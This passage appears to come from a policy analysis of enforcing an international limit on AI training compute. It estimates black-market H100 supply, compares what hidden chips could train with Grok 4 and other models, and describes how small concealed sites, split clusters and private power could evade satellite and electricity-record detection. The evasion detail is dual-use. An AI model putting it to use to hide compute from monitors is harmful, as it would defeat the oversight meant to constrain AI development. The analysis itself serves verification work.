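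Today's sellers mostly handle small lots. The *Wall Street Journal* found in 2024 that many sellers had dozens of chips a month. One seller told the *New York Times* that companies ordered 200 to 300 at a time, and another described an order of 2,000. Even with fabs running, a large order attracts attention. According to Epoch, one broker's $120 million order for about 2,400 chips was big enough to trigger a compulsory inspection by Nvidia, but Epoch still counts those chips as smuggled.

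As a rough example, suppose 200 sellers each offer 50 chips in a year, for a total of 10,000. If the chips are evenly divided among four incompatible types, only 50 sellers have the type that a particular buyer needs. To assemble 1,000 matching chips, the buyer must deal with 20 of those sellers and take 40% of the year's supply of that type.

Each deal also risks exposure. If, for illustration, 5% of sellers are police informants or under surveillance, the buyer of one server has a 5% chance of meeting such a seller, while a buyer who makes 20 deals has a 64% chance. A broker could reduce the buyer's risk by collecting the chips for him, but the broker would then have to make the same 20 deals.

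Renting avoids some of this because the customer needs only one operator with enough chips. For a large training run, though, somebody must still have assembled a matching cluster.

### What the remaining chips could train

These calculations use the H100's speed in 16-bit arithmetic and assume 40% utilisation. A project that managed to train in 8-bit arithmetic at the same utilisation could do up to twice as much computation.

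At those settings, 100,000 H100s perform about 3.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 100 days. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and a year later it still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run. Developers do not always publish enough information for such an estimate, so newer models may have taken more.

The two are closer in chip time than in operations. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours, equivalent to running 100,000 H100s for about 102 days. To reach 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations in that time, the chips would have needed to run at about 57% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, or half that in 8-bit. Epoch warns of significant uncertainty because it worked from xAI's public statements, which are often vague.

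| H100s running for 100 days | Operations | Multiple of MIRI's limit (10<sup>24</sup>) | A model of similar size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 340 | Grok 4, about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
| 10,000 | 3.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 34 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, about 3.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| 1,000 | 3.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 3.4 | DeepSeek-R1, about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| 290 | 10<sup>24</sup> | 1 | – |

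Epoch AI based its estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, on Anthropic's remarks about the cost, so it is uncertain by about a factor of three either way. The figure for DeepSeek-R1 is from Scher and colleagues, who put OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B slightly higher, at 5 × 10<sup>24</sup>.

Almost no one could train a model to match Grok 4. Epoch estimates that training Grok 4 cost $490 million and used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity, an average of about 126 megawatts for 102 days. After ten years of a production ban, a single buyer would need all 51,000 remaining chips, including those not for sale, and would have to run them for most of a year. Only a state that had hidden the chips itself could plausibly do this.

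Breaking MIRI's limit on training runs would be far easier than competing with the leading laboratories. A cluster of 10,000 H100s would cross the limit in three days, 1,000 would cross it in about a month, and 80, or ten servers, would cross it in a year. A black market too small to support a rival to the leading laboratories could therefore still supply hundreds of illegal training runs that exceed MIRI's limit.

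The same number of chips could also become more dangerous over time. Scher and colleagues expect better algorithms and data to make a model trained with 10<sup>24</sup> operations more capable, perhaps much more, which is one reason their agreement also restricts research. If training became ten times as efficient over the decade, 51,000 old chips could train as capable a model as 510,000 could today. That is more than twice the number hidden at the start.

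### How small a site can escape detection

The assumed seizure rate of 10% depends on authorities finding hidden sites. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude in *How to Catch a GPU* that, without deliberate concealment, authorities could find most sites of about 10,000 H100e or more, but their chances would fall sharply below that size.

Large sites are easier to spot than small ones mainly because of their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100e gives off about 10 megawatts of heat, and its owner would normally install large cooling towers or water-cooled chillers. The chips fit into a building of about 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of American commercial buildings below about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so one on such a small building would stand out in satellite pictures. A site with 1,000 H100e could use air-cooled chillers like those at a hospital or supermarket. A site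 with 100 H100e fits in a 12-metre container cooled by ordinary air-conditioning units.

Koopmanschap and Barten support the figure of 10,000 with one test of a program that looks for data centres in satellite images. It found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones in its sample, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. Because the test included no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, the method's actual detection threshold could be as low as a few thousand chips. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their number rests on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

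Electricity records would be of limited help. A power company can see a steady demand of 10 megawatts, but factories, cryptocurrency mines and ordinary data centres also have one. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 of at least 0.1 megawatts, which is enough for 100 H100e. An owner with a private generator would not appear in the records.

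Deliberate concealment makes all of this worse. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, though the larger ones would be difficult to hide. They try to set an upper limit on hidden capacity by counting chips. Epoch had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving on the order of a million, but this last estimate is a judgement rather than a calculation. A million chips in one place would in any case need a large power station.

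Koopmanschap and Barten also argue that if no new chips can escape, authorities need to search for hidden sites only when the agreement begins. Under a production ban, this holds only if insiders do not steal registered chips. With the leak assumed above, new hidden sites could keep appearing as long as registered chips still worked.

Owners could also split their chips among several sites to avoid detection by satellite. The 51,000 chips left after ten years of a production ban would fill 51 sites of 1,000 chips, each too small to stand out in satellite images. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that a developer could train one model across several distant clusters of 5,000 chips, each drawing only about 6 megawatts. It recommends tracking chips rather than data centres.

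For unregistered chips, that means watching the people who trade them. In the market described above, a buyer who wanted 5,000 matching chips would have to buy lots of 50 from 100 sellers. Only 50 such sellers would appear each year, so the purchases would take two years. If one seller in 20 was an informant, the buyer would almost certainly meet at least one. Someone who had stored 5,000 matching chips before the ban would not have to buy from anyone.
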